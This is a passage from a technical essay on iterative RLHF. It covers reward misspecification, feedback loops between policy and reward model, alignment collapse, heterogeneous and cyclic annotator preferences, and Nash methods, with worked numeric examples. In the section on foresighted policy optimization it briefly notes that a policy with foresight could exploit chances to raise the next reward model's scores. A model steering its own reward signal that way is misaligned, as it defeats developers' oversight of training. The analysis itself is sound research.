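where P is the true choice probability and the KL divergence compares two coin flips with different odds. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove this for DPO, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. If some θ gets every pair right, the divergence can be zero everywhere and the weights don't matter. Otherwise the fit accepts errors on rare pairs to reduce errors on common ones.

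Their example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable parameter, which amounts to estimating reward from a single feature with values 1, −1 and 0. If almost every comparison is between the first and third responses, the fit gives the feature a weight of about 1, because that reproduces the difference in their true rewards. The second response, the best of the three, then has an estimated reward of about −1 and ranks last. Starting from a uniform reference policy with β = 1, the average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. This happens even with unlimited labels from annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

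Gopalan and colleagues blame the limited range of policies that a network can express. A separate reward model with more capacity could learn the right rewards from the same data, so DPO is not equivalent to reward fitting here. To fix this, they add auxiliary variables to the DPO loss, which let the implied rewards differ from those the policy alone can express.

Misspecification can also come from the annotators. Suppose they prefer response X to Y 51% of the time, X to Z 51% of the time, and Y to Z 99% of the time. They prefer X to both alternatives, but no set of rewards produces these three numbers. If the policy produces Z 98% of the time, most comparisons between different responses involve Z, and the fit ranks Y far above X. If Z makes up only 1% of responses and X and Y share the rest, the fit ranks X slightly above Y.

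Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove a strong version of this for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses win rates instead of Bradley–Terry rewards. For any number of responses above two, there are consistently ordered preferences under which the choice of sampling policy can make IPO rank the best response anywhere except last.

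### Three responses and one feature

The feedback loop adds the problem that each estimate determines the next set of weights. For example, a new prompt might have three responses, where A is too short, B is about the right length, and C is too long. Their true rewards are 0, 2 and 1, but the reward model's only feature is length, with values 0, 1 and 2.

Comparing only A with B would give an estimate of 2, because B is one unit longer and its reward is 2 higher. Comparing only B with C would give −1, and only A with C would give 0.5. An estimate from a mix of pairs is a compromise between these values, weighted by how often each pair appears. The table shows results for a developer who starts from a uniform reference policy, uses β = 0.1, and refits on an unlimited number of comparisons from the latest round only. J is calculated from the true rewards.

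| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | J of the sampling policy | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 1.4% | 98.6% | 0.91 | −0.92 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.01% | almost 0 | −0.11 | 2.0 |
| 4 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 0.89 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | −0.11 | 2.0 |

The first estimate favours long responses, so the second round consists almost entirely of C. The informative pairs in that round mostly compare C with B, and B wins them, so the new estimate favours short responses. The next policy therefore produces A, which loses to B because it is too short, and the estimate favours long responses again. From then on the policy alternates between C and A. Annotators prefer B in every round, but the policy never converges to B, because a reward proportional to length is always highest at one end of the range.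 The untrained policy's J of 1.00 is higher than that of any later round. The true target policy would have a J of 1.89.

With unlimited data, even the rarest comparisons determine the estimate. A real developer at β = 0.1 would run out of informative pairs, because in the fourth round only about one pair in 240 million contains two different responses. But the estimates also alternate under less extreme policies. At β = 0.3 they are 0.4, −0.2, 0.7, −0.6 and 1.5, and they approach a cycle between about 1.8 and −1.0. At least 0.4% of pairs remain informative, which gives about 45 useful comparisons in a batch of 10,000.

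### The refitting map and its stable point

The whole cycle can be written as a function. Let π_θ be the policy that the closed form produces from θ, and let

T(θ) = θ†(π_θ)

be the estimate that a developer would obtain by refitting on unlimited data from that policy. T is the refitting map, and a stable point is a value with T(θ) = θ. If the reward model is correct and the pairs are informative, T(θ) equals θ* whatever θ is, so a single refit with enough data reaches the truth. Under misspecification, T varies with θ, and how steeply it varies determines whether the loop settles.

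The study of models whose deployment changes the data they later train on is known as performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the standard condition for repeated refitting to converge. In the version stated by Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, it reads

‖T(θ) − T(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ·‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = L·S/m.

L is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution of comparisons moves when θ moves by one unit. S measures how much the gradient of the loss changes when a data point changes. The constant m is the minimum curvature of the loss, so when m is large, the estimate moves little in response to changes in the data. If ρ is below 1, each round reduces the distance between any two estimates to at most ρ times its previous value, and the loop converges to a unique stable point from any start.

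In RLHF, the condition becomes harder to meet as β falls. Since the policy depends only on θ/β, halving β doubles L. A small β also leaves fewer informative pairs and therefore less curvature. A pair of identical responses adds no curvature, so the usual assumption that every data point adds some holds only with a regularization term. *Performative Prediction* shows that this kind of curvature is necessary for a general guarantee, even when the data change only slightly with the model.

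When β = 0.1, the length example has only one stable point, θ ≈ 0.078. The slope of T there is about −4.3, so an estimate that is 0.01 too high becomes 0.043 too low after the next refit. The loop therefore moves away from the stable point unless it starts exactly on it. The slope becomes less steep as β grows, passing −1 at about β = 0.44. At β = 0.5, successive estimates are 0.43, 0.05, 0.38, 0.09 and 0.35, and they slowly converge to 0.22.

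Smaller steps also help. If the developer at β = 0.1 moves only a fifth of the way from the old estimate to the new fit each round, the estimate goes to 0.085, then to 0.078, and stays there. The policy then gives A 13% of the time, B 27% and C 60%, for a J of 1.13. No other value of θ gives a noticeably higher J, so this is about the best the developer can do with a single feature.

A stable point can still be a poor one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a stable point, which has the lowest loss on the data it induces, from an optimal point, which has the lowest loss when every candidate is judged on its own induced data. In general, neither property implies the other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems whose only stable point has the highest loss of any candidate when each is judged on its own induced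 data. In RLHF, both kinds of point are defined by the error in predicting choices, and reducing that error is not quite the goal. A policy can make choices easy to predict by producing pairs in which one response is clearly preferable, without making its responses any better.

When ρ is well above 1, finding a stable point can be computationally intractable in general. Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by randomizing among several models. They prove that some mixture is always stable, meaning that no single model would have a lower loss on the data the mixture induces. They also prove that an algorithm can find such a mixture to within ε after about d·log(1/ε) deployments, ignoring smaller factors, where d is the number of features. For a reward model with 4,096 features and ε = 0.01, that is about 19,000 rounds. RLHF has fewer than ten, so the method is better suited to small models.

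Chen, He and colleagues analyse IPO loops that also refresh the reference policy. Aggressive updates with mostly on-policy data can make the policy collapse onto a few responses, or oscillate if annotators' preferences are cyclic. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence, and they extend the analysis to DPO.

### The policy as leader and the reward model as follower

The length example assumes that the developer optimizes the policy against the current estimate and ignores the next refit. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this short-sightedness is the loop's main defect. They treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader because it determines which responses appear in the data, and the reward model is the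 follower because it is refit to those data.

Let ω be the weights of the policy network and θ̂(ω) the estimate obtained by refitting on the responses that this network produces. The leader's objective is

F(ω) = J(ω, θ̂(ω)),

where J now uses the estimated reward. Changing ω affects F in two ways, and the chain rule separates them:

∇F = ∇_ω J + (dθ̂/dω)ᵀ·∇_θ J

The first term is the standard policy gradient. It treats the reward model as fixed and raises the probability of responses that currently score well. The second is the parameter-steering term, which accounts for how the policy's responses will change the reward model at the next refit. Ordinary RLHF computes only the first term.

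To interpret the second term, the researchers use influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that measures how far an estimate moves when one data point gets slightly more weight. They first consider a simplified setting in which annotators give each response a numerical score, r*, and the reward model minimizes the squared error. Optimizing F is then the same as running ordinary RLHF on an effective reward. For a linear reward model it is

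r̃(x,a) = r̂(x,a) + [r*(x,a) − r̂(x,a)]·φ̄ᵀH⁻¹φ(x,a),

where r̂ is the estimated reward, φ̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and H is the curvature matrix of the reward model's loss. Suppose the reward model gives a response 3, its true value is 2, and the multiplier φ̄ᵀH⁻¹φ is 0.4. The effective reward is 2.6, so a policy optimized against it has less reason to produce the overrated response. An underrated response gains in the same way.

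Gauthier and colleagues call the failure of ordinary RLHF "alignment collapse". The policy shifts towards responses that the reward model overrates, and refitting on those responses leaves the reward model unable to correct the policy. They give two accounts of the mechanism that don't quite match. In one, refitting reinforces the reward model's errors. In the other, refitting corrects them, but by then the policy has moved on to responses the reward model has not yet learned to score accurately. The length example fits the second account, since every refit corrects the last error and creates the opposite one.

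When the reward model is linear and the policy always produces a single best response, the feedback loop never changes the direction of the reward estimate w. A response is a vector y, the reward model scores it as w·y, and a penalty of (β/2)‖y‖² replaces the KL divergence. The best response to w is then w/β, which points in the same direction as w, so refitting on that one response can only lengthen or shorten w.

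The loop also overshoots along that direction. With the settings of their linear experiment, true utility peaks at 10 for a response of length 3.5. Even if the initial weights point exactly at this peak, the formula gives an equilibrium at length 5.0, where utility is only 5.0. The reward model then correctly scores the one response the policy produces, apart from a tiny effect of weight decay. But the policy is deterministic, so the result combines misspecification with a complete lack of coverage.

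### Foresighted policy optimization

Their correction, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering term back to the objective with an adjustable strength. The exact term requires the inverse of H, which is impractical to compute for a large network. They replace H with the identity matrix, replace the policy's average gradient with the gradient for the response being scored, and use the current reward model without waiting for it to finish refitting. In the simplified setting this leaves

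correction = [r*(x,a) − r̂(x,a)]·‖∇_θ r̂(x,a)‖².

The approximation is arguably better for alignment than the exact term, because its squared gradient is never negative and so it always penalizes overrated responses. The multiplier in the exact term can be negative, which gives an overrated response a bonus. The leader's objective also contains the estimated reward, so perfect foresight would include any opportunity to raise the next reward model's scores.

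This guarantee does not hold for pairwise comparisons. For a linear model, the correction for response a against a′ is −δ·φ(x,a)·Δφ, where δ is the amount by which the reward model overstates the probability that a wins. In the length example, when B is overrated against C, φ(B)·Δφ = 1·(1 − 2) = −1, so B gets a bonus. Refitting on that pair lowers B's reward relative to C's but raises B's own score, which determines the correction. Adding the same constant to every feature would change the correction without changing any choice probability.

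The correction also depends on the true reward, which a developer doesn't know. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a "lookahead" correction that estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. If refitting has just lowered a response's score, the earlier score was probably too high, and they assume that the new one still is. In their language-model experiment, this estimate had the correct sign 93% of the time.

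### Experiments on alignment collapse

The first experiment used a linear reward model and responses with 50 dimensions. Only three dimensions affected true utility, which had a sharp peak that a linear function can't represent. Over 300 rounds, ordinary RLHF put increasing weight on the 47 irrelevant dimensions and true utility fell, while FPO ended close to the peak.

The second experiment replaced the linear reward model with a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Responses had ten dimensions, and utility again peaked at 10. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 gradient steps and the reward model trained on a buffer of the latest 50 samples. Ordinary RLHF moved towards the peak and then drifted away, whereas FPO converged close to it. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave the same pattern.

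In both experiments, FPO used the true utility in its correction, while ordinary RLHF used only the reward model's estimate of it. Some of FPO's advantage may therefore come from better information rather than foresight.

The researchers then varied the capacity of the reward model under ordinary RLHF. With 32 units per layer, the policy remained far from the peak, but with 256 units the collapse largely disappeared. Enlarging the buffer from 1 sample to 500 did not consistently help, but keeping the full history did. The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction, but at all 81 points they checked along a training run, the curvature was negative in some direction.

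The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A frozen copy of the same model served as the annotator, and its true reward for a response was based on the probability it assigned to the text. The reward model was a DeBERTa network with only its final layer trainable. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short responses to a prompt, the method under test selected one, and the policy trained on it. Afterwards the models answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, and Qwen3.5-9B judged the answers in pairs, with no labels showing which model had produced them.

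| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true rewards vs ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true rewards vs lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Only the second row tests a method that a developer could use, and the evidence for that method is modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. All training runs used a single random seed. All three models scored about 49% on the MMLU benchmark, so there was no loss of general knowledge.

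The experiment doesn't establish that alignment collapse occurred in a language model. The comparisons leave out the starting model, so ordinary RLHF may have improved its answers, but by less than FPO did. The evaluation also measured truthfulness, while the simulated annotator rewarded probable text, so a policy could do well on one and badly on the other. A stronger experiment would track the annotator's reward from round to round and include a baseline that uses that reward directly to choose among the eight responses.

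### Why a loop need not amplify error

Critics of repeated training often expect a model's influence on its own data to drown out whatever was true at the start. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that the opposite can happen. In the basic model, the average outcome for an input is α·f* + b·f. Here f* is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, f is the model's current prediction, and b is the strength of the feedback. Refitting with squared error and a penalty δ on large predictions gives

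f_next = (α·f* + b·f) / (1 + δ).

If |b| is less than 1 + δ, the predictions converge to α/(1 + δ − b) times the stable signal. Suppose α = 0.1 and b = 2, so the feedback is twenty times as strong as the signal. With no penalty, the predictions grow without bound. With δ = 3, their distance to the limit halves each round, and they settle at 0.05·f*, which is far too small but ranks the inputs correctly.

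Convergence can be slow when the feedback is strong. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on how a platform ranks its items and 10% on their quality. With b = 0.9 and no penalty, repeated refitting converges to the items' quality, but 53% of the initial error remains after six rounds.

Hardt's result also holds for logistic regression, so it covers a case that the likelihood argument does not, where annotators' tastes shift towards the deployed model. Suppose the log-odds of each choice are θ*·Δφ + 0.5·θ̂·Δφ, where θ̂ is the estimate behind the current policy. Repeated refitting then converges to 2θ*, which has the right direction but twice the true scale. The KL-penalized policy also depends on the scale, so it becomes the policy that the true rewards would produce with half the β.

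If the feedback varies between inputs, even their ranking can change. For example, suppose two inputs have stable signals of 1.0 and 0.8, and only the second has feedback, with b = 0.5. The second input's prediction settles at 1.6, above the first's 1.0.

Under Hardt's theorem, deployment can change how often each input appears in almost any way, as long as no input disappears completely. These changes are harmless because the model can fit each input separately, so the best prediction for one doesn't depend on how common the others are. In the length example the model can't do this, because one weight has to account for three different comparisons. Changing which responses appear therefore corrupts the estimate only when the reward model is too limited to fit them all at once.

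### Richer reward models and wider sampling

If limited capacity causes the problem, a richer reward model should remove it. In the length example, adding squared length as a second feature is enough. The weights 3.5 and −1.5 then reproduce the true rewards exactly. The first refit recovers these weights, and the policy then gives B 99.995% of the time. This fix requires no foresight or special sampling, and it agrees with the effect of the larger network in the experiments by Gauthier and colleagues.

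Evidence from language models mostly supports this reply. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators. The reward models they fitted had only 70 or 160 million parameters, so these probably could not represent the true reward exactly. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and most results are averages over eight random seeds.

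The gap between estimated and true reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, policies that moved far from the starting model ended with negative true scores, but after four rounds the scores stayed positive at the same distance. This held even when the reward model trained only on the latest comparisons, as in the length example, and the policy restarted from the original model each time. The larger reward models consistently did better. This fits an earlier finding in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that larger reward models and more data both reduce the damage from optimizing an imperfect reward.

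However, the improvement slowed after three rounds, and a small gap remained under every design. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, a policy that had gone badly wrong usually didn't recover, even though the reward model was receiving new labels. So the experiment showed no general tendency for the loop to make the reward estimate worse, but some policies remained damaged after the estimate improved.

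The other part of the reply is to sample more widely. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data doesn't depend on the model, the contraction factor falls from ρ to (1 − α)·ρ. A developer can create this share by drawing some pairs from a fixed policy in every round.

In the length example at β = 0.1, the estimate still oscillates when a tenth of the pairs come from the uniform reference policy, cycling through 0.43, 0.20, −0.15 and 1.02. When half come from it, the estimate converges to 0.38, but the resulting policy gives C 98% of the time and has a J of 0.92, below the untrained policy's 1.00. Wider sampling can thus stop the oscillation without fixing the reward model. The estimate becomes the best compromise across all three responses, and the policy then over-optimizes it.

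### What would test the reply

A developer can look for misspecification without knowing θ* by fitting one reward model to the first round's comparisons and another to a later round's, then comparing their predictions on the same held-out pairs. If the reward model is correct, the two fits should differ only by sampling error. In the length example, with 10,000 comparisons per round, the first two estimates are 0.43 and −0.92, a gap of about ten standard errors. The annotators and their instructions must stay the same, since a change in either could produce a similar gap.

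Testing whether the loop itself causes harm requires a controlled experiment. Researchers would use a large scorer to supply the true reward, and fit reward models of several sizes at several values of β. For each combination, they would compare three sources of pairs: the latest policy, a fixed broad policy, and an equal mixture of the two. Each source would provide the same number of informative comparisons, so that a lack of information isn't mistaken for corruption. After every round, the researchers would measure J and the error in reward differences on a fixed set of pairs.

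If the reply is right, the differences between successive estimates should shrink to sampling error as the reward model gets larger, even at β between 0.01 and 0.1. If the loop corrupts the estimate, on-policy data should produce a larger error than the fixed sampler, and that error should persist or grow as each round adds labels. Adding lookahead FPO to the on-policy runs would show whether it helps once the reward model is large enough or only compensates for one that is too small.

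## The view that there is no single reward parameter to find

A richer reward model fixes the length example because there is one true reward for it to learn. If annotators want different things, the comparisons mix several reward parameters, and extra capacity doesn't separate them. Researchers who start from this problem argue that with more rounds, the estimate converges to the wrong quantity or doesn't converge at all. They add that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that annotators' preferences can change while the developer is still collecting labels, sometimes because of the model.

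### A minority with strong preferences

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B. For 70% of annotators, A's reward is 1 lower than B's, and for the other 30% it is 4 higher. On average, A's reward is 0.7·(−1) + 0.3·4 = 0.5 higher than B's.

Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model. Members of the larger group choose A 27% of the time and members of the smaller group 98%, so A wins 48.3% of all comparisons. A fit with a single reward gap therefore converges to log(0.483/0.517), or about −0.07, as data accumulates. This is a pseudo-true parameter, and changing the sampling policy cannot improve it because A against B is the only informative pair. If the reference policy gives each response half the time and β = 0.1, the fitted policy gives A only a third of the time. Measured with average rewards, J falls from the reference policy's 0.25 to 0.16, while the best policy would reach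 0.43.

The error comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. If the smaller group's gap were 40 instead of 4, the average would rise to 11.3, but A would still win only 48.8% of comparisons, because that group already chooses A almost every time. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses the same kind of example and derives a general formula for normally distributed feature differences. In that case, the fit points in the direction of a weighted average of individual parameters. Each person's weight is the variance of their choices, so people with strong preferences count least because they choose predictably.

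### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. For example, with two responses, A would also win 48.3% of comparisons in a second population where everyone has a gap of −0.07. The two populations produce identical data, although their average gaps have opposite signs. Further rounds would only measure the 48.3% more precisely. The theorem covers any continuous preference model with at least two responses and two types of people.

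What the fit does learn is a ranking by Borda score, named after an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the sampling policy. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the case where every response can have its own reward. Setting the derivative of the expected log-likelihood to zero gives, for each response a,

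E[σ(r(a) − r(a′))] = E[P(a preferred to a′)],

where a′ comes from the sampling policy. The right side is the Borda score of a, and the left side rises with r(a), so a higher score always means a higher fitted reward.

In a feedback loop, the current policy supplies the opponents in this average. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people. One type assigns rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, at 5. If the first two responses are equally common in the data, raising the third's share from 2% to 4% moves the top rank from the second response to the first.

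A loop can cross that threshold by itself. With a uniform reference policy, β = 0.05 and unlimited labels, the first estimate ranks the first response highest. The resulting policy produces the third response only about 1% of the time, so the next estimate ranks the second response highest. Its lead is tiny, so it gets only 53% of the following round's responses, compared with 99.995% under the average reward.

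To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options of 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appears as an opponent could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the winner. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. The survey questions have a few fixed options, so these figures may not apply to chatbot responses.

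### Whether the average is the right target

Comparisons determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant. Shirali and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, a weighted average of people's rewards is the only way to combine them that ranks responses the same way whatever those constants are. Ranking responses by the reward of the worst-off person, for example, can give different results depending on the constants.

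Averaging also assumes that rewards are comparable between people, which the choices don't establish. Someone who picks A 98% of the time gets a fitted gap of 4, but they may be consistent without caring much. Anyone who rejects comparing intensities can reasonably prefer a rule that counts wins, and under that rule −0.07 is not an error. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the Borda ranking has the drawback of favouring responses that nobody minds over ones that some people love and others dislike. It also still depends on the sampling policy.

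### Ways to recover the average

Knowing which labels come from the same person helps. If one annotator judges A against B twice, independently, the two answers agree 71% of the time on average in the 70/30 population, but only 50% of the time if everyone has a gap of −0.07. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, and add a correction for that variance to DPO. The correction uses an approximation that assumes modest disagreement. In the 70/30 case it gives a variance of about 1.7 instead of the true 5.25, and the estimated gap moves to −0.12, further from the average.

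Exact recovery of the average reward is possible with a panel containing every type of person in equal numbers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous panel chose A rather than B are exp(the sum of its members' reward gaps), so the average can be calculated from unanimous verdicts. But unanimous verdicts can be rare. A panel of ten with seven members from the larger group and three from the smaller would agree about once in 10,000 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every consistent loss that trains the policy directly must discard the disagreements. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them avoids this waste, but it requires more training and knowledge of each annotator's type.

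Aouad and colleagues need no information about annotators, but they assume that individual parameters are spread symmetrically around the mean θ̄. The majority then prefers whichever response has the higher average reward. Their sign estimator therefore picks the θ whose predicted winners match the labels most often, regardless of how decisive the choices are. It recovers the direction of θ̄ but not its length, so the developer must set the strength of the policy update some other way. Its error shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons instead of the usual four.

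They tested the method on 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from survey answers. The angle between the estimate and the true average fell from 63° with ordinary fitting to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked differently from the average fell from about 12% to 8%. The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some asymmetry, but it fails in the 70/30 case because most choices there favour B.

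Response times also provide information about preferences. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence accumulates noisily until it reaches a threshold for one option. In this model, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and stronger preferences produce faster decisions. In the 70/30 case, the smaller group would decide in about half the time. They prove that choices and times together identify the average gap even if each anonymous person answers only once, provided that everyone has the same threshold. Their real data came from choices between sooner and later rewards. Comparing two long responses takes much more reading, and the reading time would have to be separated from the time spent deciding.

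### When majority preferences form a cycle

A majority ranking may not exist, whereas an average reward does, even when we can't infer it from comparisons. Suppose three equally large groups rank responses X, Y and Z. The first group's ranking is X > Y > Z, the second's is Y > Z > X, and the third's is Z > X > Y. Two thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X.

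No reward function reproduces these majorities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X must add up to zero, but here they add up to 3·log 2, or 2.08. A developer can run this check on real responses without knowing any features. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.12.

IPO, the relative of DPO that uses win rates, can at least take such preferences as input. Its objective is the policy's win rate against responses from a sampling policy μ, minus the usual KL penalty. The solution, in the form that Chen, He and colleagues use, is

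π(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x)·exp(w(a)/β),

where w(a) is the probability that a beats a response from μ. This is the closed form from earlier with the Borda score in place of the reward. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, values of β here are not directly comparable with those in DPO.

Chen, He and colleagues then let the policy influence the next round in two ways. A share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed one. The reference policy also moves towards the current policy by an amount α, where α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it completely. Up to a constant, one round is

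log π_next = α·log π + (1 − α)·log π_ref + w/β.

If this process settles, log π = log π_ref + w/(β(1 − α)). Refreshing the reference therefore has the same eventual effect as reducing the penalty from β to β(1 − α).

In a three-way cycle where each response beats the next with probability ½ + m, and with uniform reference and fixed sampling policies, a small departure from equal shares changes in size by a factor of

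√(α² + m²λ²/(3β²))

each round. If this factor exceeds 1, the loop oscillates. The table applies the formula to X, Y and Z, where m = 1/6.

| β | Reference refresh α | On-policy share λ | Factor per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | Settles quickly |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1.92 | Oscillates |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.96 | Settles slowly |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.02 | Oscillates |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.89 | Settles |

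With the settings in the second row, a policy that starts at 40% X, 30% Y and 30% Z gives Z 92% of the time by the sixth round. It later gives Y 93% of the time, then X 93%, and so on, and each favourite loses to the one that replaces it. Every time, the developer sees a win rate near two thirds against the previous policy, which looks like steady progress.

For arbitrary preferences, Chen, He and colleagues prove convergence to a single policy when α + λ‖P − ½‖/(2β) is below 1. Here P is the matrix of win probabilities, and ‖P − ½‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector after ½ is subtracted from every entry. This condition is conservative, since for the cycle with α = 0 and λ = 1 it guarantees convergence when β is above 0.144, but oscillation begins only when β is below 0.096.

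### Collapse without a cycle

Consistent preferences cause a different problem. If 60% of choices favour one of two responses, its win rate against any mixture of the two is 0.1 higher than the other's. With β = 0.1 and an even, fixed reference policy, IPO gives the preferred response 73% of the time. This share settles at 88% with α = 0.5 and at 99.995% with α = 0.9. With α = 1, the odds in its favour multiply by e every round and the other response disappears, even if 40% of people always prefer it.

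Chen, He and colleagues prove this kind of collapse for all strictly "strongly transitive" preferences, in which a response's advantage grows as its opponent gets worse. For α below 1, their lower bound on the top response's share approaches 1 as α approaches 1. They also attribute the collapse partly to on-policy sampling, but the exponent in that bound contains λ(1 − λ), which is zero when the loop is fully on-policy, so the bound is uninformative in that case.

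A simpler calculation shows why on-policy sampling sharpens IPO's policy. Suppose two good responses have Bradley–Terry rewards of 1 and 0, and a poor one has −5. Against the poor response, the good ones win 99.8% and 99.3% of the time, a difference of 0.004. Against an even mixture of the two good responses, they win 62% and 38%. At β = 0.05, the odds of the better response over the other good one rise from 1.09 to about 100 once the policy stops producing the poor response. A Bradley–Terry fit would recover a reward gap of 1 in both cases, so this sharpening comes from using win rates as rewards.

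The experiments used the HelpSteer dataset, which scores responses on several qualities. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, the researchers picked a quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. This gave 118 cyclic and 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences. Over 3,000 rounds, raising α or λ/β generally increased oscillation in the cyclic sets and drove the policy towards a single response in the strongly transitive sets. The researchers did not train a language model. Picking a quality separately for each pair also helps to create cycles, so the experiments show how the loop behaves given a cycle but not how often human preferences contain one.

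### Seeking a Nash equilibrium

A cycle has no best response, but it does have a policy that no other policy beats. Nash methods look for it by treating alignment as a game between two policies. As Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, set it out, the first policy's payoff is

P(π beats π′) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π′‖π_ref),

and the second policy tries to minimize this. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. The equilibrium here is unique, and both sides play the same policy. For X, Y and Z with a uniform reference, it gives each response a third of the time.

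That equilibrium satisfies π ∝ π_ref·exp(w/β) with opponents drawn from π itself, so it is also the stable point of a fully on-policy IPO loop with a fixed reference. The oscillating loop in the table circles this point without reaching it, but taking smaller steps makes it converge. The update in the last row moves only a fifth of the way, on a logarithmic scale, from the current policy to the policy that the second row's update would produce. Both rows have the same stable point because 0.25·(1 − 0.8) = 0.05.

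Nash methods still have to find rare responses. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which, with probability at least one half, a standard iterative method stays a constant distance from equilibrium until it has used about exp(1/(4β))/8 samples. That is about 19 samples at β = 0.05 and 33,500 at β = 0.02. Xie and colleagues proved a similar delay for online DPO. The method Nan and colleagues propose adds a second policy that searches for opponents the data cover poorly.

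An equilibrium does not recover the average reward either. In the 70/30 case, B wins slightly more often, so the equilibrium favours B. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare. This guarantee limits the loss, but Nash learning can still make the wrong choice on a given prompt.

### How much the first two rounds achieve

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, compare Nash learning with a simpler procedure based on a Markov chain. Let U(a,a′) measure how strongly people prefer a′ to a. Starting from a response a, the chain draws the next response from π_ref(a′|x)·exp(U(a,a′)), rescaled to sum to one, and repeats. If U is the difference between the two responses' rewards, the current response's reward cancels in the rescaling, so a single step gives the ordinary RLHF policy.

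Otherwise, let u be the largest error in the best approximation of U by a function of a plus a function of a′. Each step multiplies the distance to the chain's final distribution by at most the smaller of u and 1 − e^(−2u), so the chain always converges.

When u is small and U is antisymmetric, the first iteration gives the RLHF policy, with each response's average advantage over reference responses as its reward. The second iteration corrects for the cyclic part by multiplying each response's probability by about 1 plus its average unexplained advantage over the responses RLHF would produce. Later iterations change the policy by amounts much smaller than u. The basic Nash iteration, which is the fully on-policy IPO loop with a fixed reference, behaves the same way.

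For example, give X, Y and Z rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in units of β, and add a cyclic advantage of 0.1 to X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. From a uniform start, the Nash iteration gives:

| Iteration | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 23.1% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 67.5% | 23.1% | 9.4% |

Koriyama and Liang suggest that two rounds may therefore capture most of the benefit when iterations are expensive. But in Nash learning U is (P − ½)/β, so the cyclic part must be small relative to β. At β = 0.05, the advantage of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of half a percentage point in the win rate. With a shift of five points, the third iteration still moves X's share by about five points. The result also describes how fast the policy approaches its limit when the developer knows U exactly, so it doesn't establish how many rounds are needed to learn preferences from noisy labels.

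### Preferences that change over time

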